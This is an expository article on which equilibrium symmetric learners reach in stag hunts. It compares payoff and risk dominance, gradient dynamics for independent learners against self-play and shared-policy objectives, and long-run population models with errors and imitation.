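# Which equilibrium symmetric learners reach in stag hunts and other coordination games

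## The stag hunt and the two ways to rank its equilibria

In a stag hunt, the players do best if they all cooperate, and anyone who cooperates alone does worst. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau's discourse on inequality, which van Damme and Carlsson quote in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993). A party of hunters wants to catch a deer, and each man knows he must keep his post. But if a hare comes within reach of one of them, he will chase it without scruple and care little that his companions lose their prey. Economists find the same structure in bank runs, team production and technologies that are useful only once enough people have adopted them. Machine learning researchers study it because agents that learn side by side can end up hunting hares instead of cooperating.

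The game has two stable outcomes. Either everyone hunts the stag, which gives higher payoffs, or everyone hunts hares, which is safer. Players may be alike because they all learn by the same rule, play against copies of themselves or share a single policy (a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action). Likeness alone does not determine which outcome they reach, since everyone does the same thing in both.

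### Payoffs and the Stag threshold

Take two players who choose between Stag and Hare at the same moment, without talking. A payoff matrix lists what a player earns in each of the four possible cases. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use four letters for the entries:

| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
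| **Player plays Stag** | h | g |
| **Player plays Hare** | c | m |

The game is symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the partner's payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the game a generalized stag hunt when h > c ≥ m > g.

A best reply is the action that earns a player most, given what the partner does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. Stag is the best reply to Stag because h exceeds c, and Hare is the best reply to Hare because m exceeds g, so the game has two equilibria. The middle condition, c ≥ m, means that a player who hunts hares loses nothing when the partner hunts the stag instead of hares, so only the lone stag hunter risks losing from a mismatch. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) does not require this condition.

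In the prisoner's dilemma, c is larger than h, so each player has a reason to abandon mutual cooperation even when sure the partner will cooperate. In a stag hunt, the only reason to abandon it is doubt about the partner. Memory of past rounds can make cooperation an equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it matters less in a stag hunt because, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, the best outcome is already an equilibrium.

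How much doubt is too much? Suppose a player thinks that the partner will play Stag with probability p. Stag is at least as good as Hare when

p·h + (1 − p)·g ≥ p·c + (1 − p)·m.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(h − c) ≥ (1 − p)(m − g). The two sides are equal at the Stag threshold,

p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g)).

Above p* the player should play Stag, and below it Hare. In the formula, h − c is what a player loses by playing Hare when the partner plays Stag, and m − g is what a player loses by playing Stag when the partner plays Hare. The threshold p* is m − g divided by the sum of the two losses.

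Now set h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −1. Hare yields 1 whatever the partner does, a successful stag hunt yields 2, and a lone stag hunter loses 1. The threshold is 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. A player who thinks the partner has a 60% chance of choosing Stag expects 0.8 from Stag, so the certain 1 from Hare is better. At 70%, the expected payoff from Stag rises to 1.1, which makes Stag the better choice.

The payoff g appears in neither equilibrium, since nobody hunts the stag alone in either of them. Yet changing g and nothing else moves the threshold a long way:

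| g (Stag alone) | Threshold p* | Each earns if both play Stag | Each earns if both play Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| −4 | 5/6 | 2 | 1 |

Dal Bó and colleagues give a more extreme pair of games, in which a lone stag hunter loses 1 in the first and 100 in the second. The threshold rises from 1/3 to about 0.98, although the payoffs at both equilibria stay the same. Games with quite different payoffs can also share a threshold. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, analyses a stag hunt with h = 4, g = 0, c = 3 and m = 2, and its threshold is again 2/3.

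In a third equilibrium, both players randomize, playing Stag with probability exactly p*. Each is then indifferent between the two actions. With the numbers above, they would earn 1 on average, no more than from hunting hares. Peysakhovich and Lerer set this equilibrium aside as extremely unstable, because any small change in either player's belief makes one action strictly better, and learning then moves both players towards a pure equilibrium.

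The threshold p* governs the basin of attraction of each pure equilibrium, the set of starting points from which a learning process ends there. If players best-reply to their beliefs and revise them towards what they observe, they reach Stag when both beliefs start above p* and Hare when both start below it.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two ways of ranking equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. In a stag hunt, this is always the equilibrium in which both players choose Stag, because h exceeds m.

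Risk dominance ranks equilibria by how well their actions hold up when players are unsure what their partner will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best reply to a partner who chooses each action with probability 1/2. So Hare is risk-dominant when p* is above 1/2, Stag is when p* is below 1/2, and neither is when p* is exactly 1/2. For two-player games in general, symmetric or not, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the losses that the two players would each suffer by deviating alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the running example, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for Stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for Hare.

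The two criteria use different information. One of the axioms behind risk dominance, as van Damme lists them, is that two games with the same best replies must get the same ranking. Payoff dominance violates this axiom. If each player in the running example receives a bonus of 2 whenever the partner plays Hare, whatever the player does, then g = 1 and m = 3. The differences h − c and m − g are unchanged, so the threshold is still 2/3 and Hare is still risk-dominant. But both playing Hare now gives each player 3, while both playing Stag gives each 2, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium is now the one where both play Hare. A player who merely best-replies to a belief faces the same decision in both games and will behave the same way. This is a fairly serious problem for anyone who expects such players to find the better equilibrium because it is better, since they never compare the payoffs of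 the two equilibria.

Van Damme and Carlsson offer a separate argument for risk dominance, which starts from slight uncertainty about the payoffs. Suppose hunting stag together yields 1, hunting it alone yields 0, and Hare always yields x, so the threshold is x. Each player gets a slightly noisy reading of x. A player who reads more than 1 plays Hare, since Stag can never yield that much. If a player reads exactly 1, the partner's reading is as likely to be higher as lower, and a partner with a higher reading plays Hare. The partner therefore plays Stag with probability at most 1/2, so Stag yields at most 1/2 on average, and Hare is better at 1 and also a little below it. The same reasoning then applies at the lower reading, and repeats until the reading falls to 1/2. Similarly, a player who reads less than 0 plays Stag, and the matching steps raise that boundary to 1/2. Each player therefore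 plays the risk-dominant action at every reading except 1/2, however small the noise.

The argument assumes very rational hunters, and van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited them with much less rationality. It also depends on both players' readings tracking the same x. If each hunter instead has a small, independent chance of meeting a tempting hare, hunting the stag can remain an equilibrium even when x is high.

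With more than two players, "risk-dominant" needs a further definition. Suppose the stag hunt succeeds only if all n players join. For two players, Harsanyi and Selten's procedure and the noise argument both put the boundary at x = 1/2. For three, Harsanyi and Selten's procedure puts it at about 0.38 and the noise argument puts it at 1/3.

### Which criterion should prevail

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority. They assumed that rational players can rely on a kind of collective rationality and will therefore pick the equilibrium they all prefer. Van Damme recounts that an objection by Robert Aumann about talk before the game led them to concede, in the postscript of their book, that the case was not compelling. In van Damme's stag hunt, a player who intends to play Hare earns 3 rather than 2 if the partner plays Stag, so he will promise to play Stag whatever he means to do,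 and the promise carries no information. When c = m, as in the running example, he gains nothing by the deception, and this objection loses its force. Harsanyi and Selten answered that anyone who thinks payoff dominance is essential to rationality has to build it into the concept from the start, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

Van Damme and Carlsson describe a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both of you to accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90% sure that the stranger will too. They believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

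Harsanyi later changed his mind and proposed a different method in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995). It measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to calculate a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. Van Damme notes that the new theory compares the riskiness of all equilibria at once and drops payoff comparisons. Either ranking alone may be insufficient to describe how people choose. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) reports an experiment in which payoff dominance and risk dominance each had an independent effect.

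The arguments above concern what reasoning players would or should choose, but a learning algorithm does not use collective rationality to select its actions. Risk dominance matters for learners mainly because it tracks the size of the basins of attraction, and because in some population models rare errors favour the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

Stag can be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. If g in the running example rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3 and Stag meets both criteria. Some definitions nevertheless treat Hare as risk-dominant in every stag hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer, for example, write in their introduction that the equilibrium in which both players forage is the risk-dominant one, and they attach no condition. Experimenters have mostly chosen games in which the two criteria conflict, which may have contributed to the confusion. Of the 18 laboratory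 treatments that Dal Bó and colleagues collected from earlier work, Hare was risk-dominant in 14 and Stag in 2.

A second slip is in footnote 5 of Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper, which reverses the criterion by calling Hunt risk-dominant when p* is above one half. Since p* is how confident a player must be that the other will play Stag for Stag to be the better choice, a high p* counts against Stag. The same footnote ends by correctly stating that the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric game has the larger basin. Dal Bó and colleagues instead report the "size of the basin of attraction of stag", which is 1 − p*, so a value above one half in their paper does favour Stag.

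Stag hunts are coordination games, in which players want to match each other. In a pure coordination game, all the equilibria give the same payoffs. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road need to swerve to the same side, and left is as good as right. Payoff dominance cannot rank these equilibria. If both kinds of mismatch are equally bad, the threshold is exactly 1/2, so risk dominance cannot rank them either. Whichever side drivers settle on is a convention, which each driver follows because the others do.

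### Three ways for learners to be symmetric

"Identical learners" can mean three different things, and the differences affect which equilibrium they reach.

Independent learners use the same algorithm but have separate parameters. Each learns to increase its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call reactive training. The learners can start from different policies and have different experiences, so one may lean towards Stag while the other leans towards Hare.

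In own-reward self-play, a single policy plays a copy of itself. Both copies always choose Stag with the same probability, though in any given round one may choose Stag and the other Hare. The training rule credits each action only with the reward of the copy that took it.

A shared-policy objective also uses one policy for every player, but training aims to maximize the return that the policy earns when everyone uses it. Changing the policy changes how every copy behaves, and the update includes the effect of all these changes on the return.

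The last two rules can give different updates for the same round of the running example. Suppose the first copy draws Stag and the second draws Hare, so their rewards are −1 and 1. Own-reward self-play credits Stag with −1 and Hare with 1, which pushes the policy towards Hare. Under a shared-policy objective, both actions receive the average of the two rewards, which is 0, so Hare's credit is reduced by the harm it did to the copy that played Stag.

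## Exact analysis of two learners and of one policy that plays itself

Where training ends depends on all four combinations of actions and how often each occurs, so a single round can't determine it. With two players and two actions each, a little calculus is enough to derive the endpoint from the definitions of the game and the training rules. The derivations assume tiny steps and no sampling noise, so each learner follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. They also measure each equilibrium's basin, the set of starting points that lead to it, as if every starting probability were equally likely, which may not be true of real starting policies.

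### Two independent learners

Suppose the first player chooses Stag with probability p and the second with probability q. The first player's expected reward is

V(p, q) = pq·h + p(1 − q)·g + (1 − p)q·c + (1 − p)(1 − q)·m.

Gradient ascent changes p in proportion to the slope of V, meaning the rate at which V rises as p rises while q stays fixed. That slope is q(h − c) − (1 − q)(m − g). Now let D = (h − c) + (m − g), the sum of the two mismatch losses and the denominator of the Stag threshold p*. The slope simplifies to D(q − p*), and the second player's slope has the same form:

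- p changes at the rate D(q − p*);
- q changes at the rate D(p − p*).

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, derived the same kind of equations for every two-player, two-action game. They assumed that both players know the payoffs and can see each other's current probabilities. In some games, the learners circle forever, although their average payoffs still approach those of a Nash equilibrium. In a stag hunt, they end in a corner of the square of possible (p, q) pairs.

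Which corner the players reach depends on where both start. Each player responds only to the partner's policy, so the two can move in opposite directions. In the running example, D = 3 and p* = 2/3. Suppose the players start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. The first player's partner is below the threshold, so p falls at an initial rate of 0.5. The second player's partner is above it, so q rises at an initial rate of 0.7. q rises faster than p falls, and both players end up hunting the stag.

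Adding the two equations shows that p + q − 2p* grows at a rate of D times itself, so it never changes sign. Subtracting them shows that the gap p − q shrinks at the same proportional rate. The learners therefore become more alike while their average moves away from p*. In general, they reach Stag if their starting probabilities average more than p* and Hare if they average less, so the boundary between the basins is the line p + q = 2p*. A pair that starts on the line converges to the mixed equilibrium. The limits at 0 and 1 do not alter the basins, because p can climb to 1 only while q is above p*, and q then climbs to 1 as well.

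When p* is at least one half, Stag's basin is a triangle in the corner of the square, with area 2(1 − p*)². In the running example this is 2/9, or 22%. Lowering g to −4 raises p* to 5/6 and shrinks the basin to 1/18, under 6%.

For players who best-reply to their beliefs, Peysakhovich and Lerer could determine the outcome only if both started on the same side of the threshold. With p* = 2/3, 1/9 of the square leads to Stag and 4/9 to Hare. In the other 4/9, one player starts above the threshold and the other below, and in their analysis the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. Gradient ascent takes a quarter of these starts to Stag and the rest to Hare.

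Other learning rules draw the boundary elsewhere. Under replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary theory, the probability of an action grows in proportion to its current size and to the action's advantage over the player's average payoff. With two actions, this multiplies the rate for p by p(1 − p), and likewise for q. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated the exact basins for a stag hunt with h = 5, g = 0, c = 4 and m = 2. Its mismatch losses are 1 and 2, as in the running example, so the result carries over unchanged. Stag's basin covers 26.4% of the square and Hare's covers 73.6%. (One sentence of their paper gives 2/3 as the probability of Hare in the mixed equilibrium, but the proof correctly uses 2/3 for Stag.)

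The boundary is now a curve between opposite corners of the square, passing through the point where both probabilities are 2/3. The factor p(1 − p) slows down a player who is nearly certain, which sometimes lets the players reach Stag. If p = 0.99 and q = 0.2, p hardly changes while q rises, and both players reach Stag. Plain gradient ascent leads from the same point to Hare, since the average of p and q is below 2/3.

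Neural-network policies usually end in a softmax, a function that turns unbounded scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent on the scores multiplies the rate for p by p²(1 − p)², so the probabilities of nearly certain players change even more slowly. Numerical integration of the resulting equations gives Stag a basin of about 30%. Hare has the larger basin under all of these rules, though the exact share depends on how the policy represents its probabilities.

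### One policy that plays a copy of itself

In own-reward self-play, q equals p at every step, so training stays on the diagonal of the square. Each copy's reward moves p in proportion to D(p − p*). The policy ends at Stag if it starts above p* and at Hare if it starts below. In the running example, it reaches Stag from a third of starting points. A softmax changes how fast p moves but not its direction, so the threshold stays at 2/3.

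A single policy that plays itself reaches Stag from a third of starting points, compared with 22% for two independent learners, even though each action is still credited only with its own copy's reward. This is because two independent learners need the average of their starting probabilities to exceed 2/3, and the average of two random numbers is that high less often than a single random number is. The comparison reverses if Stag is risk-dominant, so using one policy for both players does not by itself favour cooperation. With p* = 1/3, a single policy reaches Stag from 2/3 of starting points, and two independent learners reach it from 7/9.

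Two independent learners that start at exactly the same point behave like one policy that plays itself, because they receive identical expected updates and so also stay on the diagonal. If they start at one half, both end at Hare whenever Hare is risk-dominant, as does a single policy that starts there.

### Maximizing what the policy earns when everyone uses it

A shared-policy objective fits cases such as self-driving cars that run the same software, an example from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*. A change to the software changes every car at once. If both players choose Stag with probability p, each expects to earn

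J(p) = p²·h + p(1 − p)(g + c) + (1 − p)²·m.

Maximizing J amounts to what the economist John Roemer calls a Kantian question: which common strategy would each player want everyone to use?

The slope of J is 2Dp − (2m − g − c). Since D is positive, J is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at

p = (2m − g − c) / (2D).

Gradient ascent moves p away from this turning point, towards Stag if p starts above it and towards Hare if p starts below it. In the running example, J(p) = 3p² − 2p + 1 and the turning point is 1/3. The policy therefore reaches Stag from two thirds of starting points, twice as many as under own-reward self-play.

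In the running example, the two training rules push the same policy in opposite directions when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. Own-reward self-play leaves out the effect of one copy's choice on the other copy's reward. When a copy chooses Stag a little more often, its partner's expected reward changes at the rate p(h − g) + (1 − p)(c − m). This rate is positive at any p above zero in a generalized stag hunt, where c is at least m. Adding it to the own-reward slope D(p − p*) gives the slope of J and lowers the threshold by (c − g)/(2D), which is 1/3 in the running example.

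**The turning point is below one half in every two-player stag hunt.** To prove it, substitute p = 1/2 into the slope of J:

D − (2m − g − c) = (h − c) + (m − g) − 2m + g + c = h − m.

Since h exceeds m, J is already rising at one half, so its lowest point lies to the left. Only h and m affect the slope at one half, because a small increase in p there makes it more likely that both copies choose Stag and less likely that both choose Hare, while the chance of a mismatch barely changes. The direction of the update therefore depends on which equilibrium has the higher payoff. A policy that starts at one half reaches Stag under the shared objective, even when Hare is risk-dominant and own-reward self-play would take it to Hare.

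Own-reward learners never make that comparison, and they behave identically in the four games below, which have the same Stag threshold. The last game is the running example with the bonus that makes Hare payoff-dominant.

| Game | h | g | c | m | Own-reward threshold | Turning point of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Van Damme's game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
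| Panageas and Piliouras' game | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Running example with bonus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the game with a turning point of 0, the shared objective leads to Stag from every starting probability above zero. In the game with the bonus, a policy that starts at one half goes to Hare.

A very low payoff for hunting alone still makes Stag harder to reach. If g in the running example falls to −4, the turning point rises from 1/3 to 5/12, and at −100 it is about 0.495. It never reaches one half, but a policy that starts slightly below one half can then end at Hare.

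That outcome is possible because J has a peak at each end. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that in games where every player receives the same payoff, a common strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no small change to it improves that payoff. A stag hunt becomes such a game if each player receives the average of the two rewards, and J is then the common payoff. The theorem guarantees that no single player gains by deviating from the final policy, but this is true of Hare as well as Stag, so it doesn't rule out ending at the worse equilibrium.

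There is probably no general shortcut either. Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding symmetric equilibria in common-payoff games is, in the worst case, exactly as hard as the problem that gradient descent solves. They conclude that gradient methods are the best available in general. A two-action stag hunt is easy, since anyone who knows the payoffs can compare J(0) with J(1).

### Which reward multiplies which action

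An agent that does not know the payoffs has to estimate slopes from the rounds it plays. A policy-gradient method does this by calculating how each parameter affects the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action, then multiplying the result by a reward. A high reward makes the action more likely in future. Call the two copies' actions a and b, their rewards R₁ and R₂, and the gradient of a log-probability ∇log π. The two rules are then:

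- **Own-reward self-play:** R₁·∇log π(a) + R₂·∇log π(b).
- **Shared-policy objective:** R₁·(∇log π(a) + ∇log π(b)).

The shared rule can use R₂ or the average of the two rewards in place of R₁, since the copies expect to earn the same. The average has less noise. At p = 1/2, the gradient with respect to p is 2 for Stag and −2 for Hare, and all four combinations of actions are equally likely. The running example then gives these updates, with the average reward in the shared rule:

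| Actions | Rewards | Own-reward update | Shared-objective update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 2, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Stag, Hare | −1, 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Hare, Stag | 1, −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Average over rounds | | −1 | 1 |

All of the disagreement comes from the mismatched rounds, in which only own-reward credit pushes the policy towards Hare.

In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) used the shared rule as one part of a method for training cooperative agents. They describe the rule as self-play and prove that in a symmetric game it is equivalent to self-play with reward sharing (Proposition D.2). This proof does not show that self-play always makes an agent care about its partner.

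The proof starts from the fact that two copies of one policy have the same expected return in a symmetric game, since swapping their labels changes nothing. Maximizing R₁ is therefore the same as maximizing half of R₁ + R₂. The proof then differentiates through both copies, so the update includes the log-probabilities of both players' actions. If the programmer instead holds the second copy fixed and differentiates only through the first, the update is again proportional to D(p − p*) and the equivalence fails. The agent then needs to receive its partner's reward explicitly to follow the gradient of the shared objective. Giving each copy the average of the two rewards is enough. This is the equal-weight case of the reward mixing that Peysakhovich and Lerer study.

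In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the sum R₁ + R₂ is always zero. Aghajohari and colleagues prove as a corollary that the shared rule's gradient is also zero. A program that used only this rule would therefore learn nothing from playing chess or Go against itself.

The same problem can occur when language models learn from games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) analyses GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares the rewards of a group of sampled responses. If training scores each response as both players of a zero-sum game within one group, the reward signal cancels exactly. Using separate copies of the policy avoids this.

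Aghajohari and colleagues also tested the effect of their self-play term. They trained agents in a six-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that searched for its best reply. With the self-play term, the agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Without it, they learned nearly the same strategy but defected in the first round instead of cooperating, so two copies did not cooperate with each other. Training against this opponent alone therefore did not teach the agents to cooperate with copies of themselves, though the experiment used a different game from the stag hunt.

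### Shared equilibria and the meaning of "parameter sharing"

The name "shared-policy objective" is easily confused with parameter sharing, a common technique in which many agents use one neural network. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) examines what kind of equilibrium this technique finds. In its setting, the network receives each agent's own observations and type, so agents can still act differently. The training rule multiplies each agent's log-probabilities by that agent's own rewards and averages the results over all agents.

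They prove that, on average, this is the same as picking one agent at random and improving its reward while the others keep the current policy. In the terms used above, this is own-reward self-play.

They then define a higher-level game in which each of two players chooses a whole policy. A player's payoff is what a randomly chosen agent earns with that player's policy when all other agents use the other player's policy. A policy is a *shared equilibrium* if it is a best reply to itself in this game. In a stag hunt, always playing Stag, always playing Hare and the mixed policy at p* are all shared equilibria, though learning moves away from the mixed policy.

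Their convergence theorem requires extended transitivity, which means that some bounded measure of skill rises by at least a minimum amount whenever a new policy does noticeably better against the old policy than the old policy does against itself. Stag hunts meet this condition. The squared distance between the policy's probability of Stag and the threshold p* works as such a measure, because every profitable change takes the policy further from p*. In the running example, this measure is 4/9 when everyone hunts hares and 1/9 when everyone hunts the stag. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence, but the "skill" that training improves may be higher at the worse equilibrium.

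Parameter sharing therefore does not determine which update rule a system uses. Vadori and colleagues point out that, of the three training approaches compared earlier by Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, only parameter sharing did not require agents to share rewards. They also cite later work in which simulated workers use one policy but earn individual incomes. Gupta and his coauthors had studied teams with a joint reward, where R₁ and R₂ are identical, so the two update rules coincide. When agents have individual rewards, the rules can lead to different equilibria, so anyone who reads that a system uses parameter sharing needs to check which rewards multiply which actions.

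### Groups in which everyone must choose Stag

To see how far the guarantee from one half extends, suppose that N players hunt together and succeed only if all of them choose Stag, in which case each earns h. If the hunt fails, each player who chose Stag earns g. A player who chooses Hare always earns m. The running example is the case N = 2.

A player whose N − 1 partners each choose Stag with probability p sees all of them do so with probability p^(N − 1). Stag is the better reply if that probability exceeds (m − g)/(h − g). The threshold for own-reward self-play is therefore

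p = ((m − g) / (h − g))^(1/(N − 1)).

For the shared objective, the expected reward is J(p) = m − p(m − g) + p^N·(h − g). Setting its slope to zero gives

p = ((m − g) / (N(h − g)))^(1/(N − 1)).

The only difference is the N that divides the inner fraction. If all the other copies have chosen Stag, one copy's switch from Hare to Stag makes the hunt succeed, and the shared objective includes every copy's gain. If the hunt fails anyway, only the copy that switched loses payoff.

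| Players | h | m | g | Own-reward threshold | Shared-objective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

With the running example's payoffs, the guarantee already fails for four players. A policy that starts at one half is below the shared threshold of 0.55 and goes to Hare, although everyone would earn twice as much from Stag. Four players with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0 still reach Stag from one half, but ten players with payoffs of 20, 12 and 0 do not.

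With N players, a policy that starts at one half reaches Stag under the shared objective only if (m − g)/(h − g) is less than N/2^(N − 1). For two players that limit is 1, so every stag hunt meets the condition. The limit falls to 3/4 for three players, 1/2 for four and about 0.02 for ten. If a failed hunt gives nothing, a successful hunt by ten players has to give each of them more than 51 times the payoff of Hare. The limit falls because each extra player halves the chance that all the others choose Stag, while counting everyone's gains only multiplies the benefit of Stag by N.

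Separate learners face a similar problem even when they all receive the team's reward. In *Fictitious Cross-Play*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) constructed a game between two teams of N players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. The best team policy is for everyone to choose 0, but a player who does so without the rest of the team usually lowers the team's score. They proved that a broad class of self-play methods misses the best policy if, for every player, the chance that all teammates initially choose 0 is below a threshold, which is roughly 1/N for large teams. With random starting policies, the probability of failure approaches 1 exponentially fast as the teams grow.

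Risk dominance is also a less reliable guide to basin size in larger groups. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example with more than two players in which the risk-dominant strategy has the smaller basin under replicator dynamics.

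## Population theory: what rare errors select in the long run

Two learners, or one policy that plays itself, end at whichever equilibrium their starting point leads to. In a population whose members occasionally make mistakes, the starting point eventually stops mattering, because enough mistakes will coincide to push the population out of any equilibrium. Given unlimited time, the population visits both all-Stag and all-Hare repeatedly, and the remaining question is what share of its time it spends at each.

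### Counting errors

The two standard models come from Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* and Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, published in the same 1993 issue of *Econometrica*.

Mailath and his coauthors begin with agents who follow a simple rule without errors. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, describe a version in which each agent picks one action per period, uses it against every other agent, and chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period. Everyone hunts stag if the share of the population that hunted stag in the previous period was above p*, and hare if it was below. Under this rule, a population in which everyone hunts stag, or everyone hunts hare, stays that way.

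The model then adds errors, which this literature calls mutations. In every period, each agent departs from the rule with a small probability ε, independently of the other agents and of the population's current state. Any state can now lead to any other, so the share of time that the population spends in each state converges to the same long-run distribution from every starting point.

As ε shrinks towards zero, the long-run distribution concentrates on a few states, often just one. A state that keeps positive probability in this limit is called stochastically stable.

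We can find that state in the running example by counting errors in a population of 100 agents. The Stag threshold is 2/3, so at all-Hare, 67 agents must hunt stag by mistake before Stag becomes the best reply, while at all-Stag, only 34 must hunt hare by mistake before Hare becomes the best reply. When ε is small, 34 simultaneous errors are vastly more likely than 67, so the population leaves all-Stag far more often than it leaves all-Hare. All-Hare is therefore stochastically stable, although everyone earns half as much as at all-Stag.

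If one randomly chosen agent revises at a time, all-Hare is exactly ((1 − ε)/ε)^33 times as likely as all-Stag in the long run, where ε is the error rate and 33 is the difference between the two error counts. Even at an error rate of 10%, this ratio is about 3 × 10^31.

In general, leaving all-Hare takes about Np* errors in a population of N, and leaving all-Stag takes about N(1 − p*). Hare is therefore selected in the long run if p* is above one half, which means that Hare is risk-dominant. As in own-reward learning, no step involves comparing the payoffs of the two equilibria.

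Young's agents know less, seeing only a sample of what earlier players did. Each period, players drawn at random from a large population play the game once, and each best-replies to their own sample. Because the samples differ, the population can escape cycles of mismatches and settle on a convention. Suppose a sample contains ten past choices. After a long run of Hare, it takes at least seven mistaken Stags in the sample to make Stag the best reply, but four mistaken Hares are enough to make Hare the best reply after a long run of Stag, so Hare again has the advantage.

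Young also gave a method for games with more than two conventions, where the population may pass through one convention on its way to another. It scores each convention by drawing one arrow out of every other convention, so that all the arrows eventually lead to the one being scored, and adding up the errors that these moves require. The score is the smallest total that any such set of arrows gives. The convention with the lowest score is stochastically stable. With two conventions, each score involves only one arrow, so the method reduces to comparing 67 with 34.

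### How long the long run is

These results describe a long-run limit that can take a very long time to reach. If the same 100 agents revise one at a time with an error rate of 10%, a population that starts at all-Stag needs on average about 80 billion revisions to reach all-Hare, or 800 million per agent. Moving from all-Hare back to all-Stag takes more than 10^42 revisions. Doubling the population multiplies the time to reach all-Hare by several hundred million, and a lower error rate lengthens it further. Over any observable period, such a population stays at the equilibrium its starting point led to.

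Glenn Ellison replies in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that the wait depends on who meets whom. He agrees that history largely determines play in a large population where everyone meets everyone. But if agents interact with only a few neighbours, a small cluster of errors can spread.

Suppose the 100 agents are arranged in a ring and each plays only with its two neighbours. A stag hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and the other hunting hare faces a Stag share of 1/2, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so it switches to Hare when it revises. If everyone is hunting stag and one agent switches to Hare by mistake, there is a two-in-three chance that one of its neighbours revises before it does. That neighbour then switches too. Each of the two now has a neighbour hunting hare, so both stay at Hare, and the block grows at both ends without further errors. A single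 error can therefore be enough to move the population away from all-Stag.

A hare hunter switches to Stag only if both neighbours hunt the stag, so moving the ring away from all-Hare requires 50 errors, one by every second agent. With an error rate of just 1%, hare hunting spreads to most of the ring within a few dozen revisions per agent.

Ellison's argument makes the prediction relevant to real time spans. When Hare is risk-dominant, this is bad for agents who would prefer to hunt the stag, but the same contagion spreads Stag when Stag is risk-dominant. With g = 0.5 and a threshold of 1/3, for example, one stag-hunting neighbour is enough to make a hare hunter switch to Stag.

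### Imitating success

Agents may copy whoever is doing well instead of working out a best reply. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (1996) that this can reverse which equilibrium is selected. In their model, agents meet in random pairs and then imitate the action that earned the higher average payoff.

Suppose each of the 100 agents meets one partner per period. At all-Hare, everyone earns 1. If two agents choose Stag by mistake and happen to meet, each earns 2, so Stag has the higher average. Everyone then copies Stag, so two errors can be enough to leave all-Hare. At all-Stag, Hare can overtake only if the average stag hunter earns less than 1, which takes 26 errors even if every mistaken hare hunter meets a stag hunter. Because all-Stag takes more errors to leave, it is now the stochastically stable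 state.

This result depends on random pairing as well as imitation. Random pairing lets a small group succeed by chance, and the imitators do not check whether its success would last. If the same two stag hunters each played all 99 other agents, each would earn 2 once and −1 in the other 98 games, and nobody would copy them. Leaving all-Hare takes two errors whatever the population size, though the chance that two particular agents meet falls as the population grows.

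Golman and Page (2009), in *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*, also compare imitation with best replies, but their agents make no errors, so the comparison concerns basins of attraction. They model individual learning as a steady drift towards the current best reply, and cultural learning as replicator dynamics.

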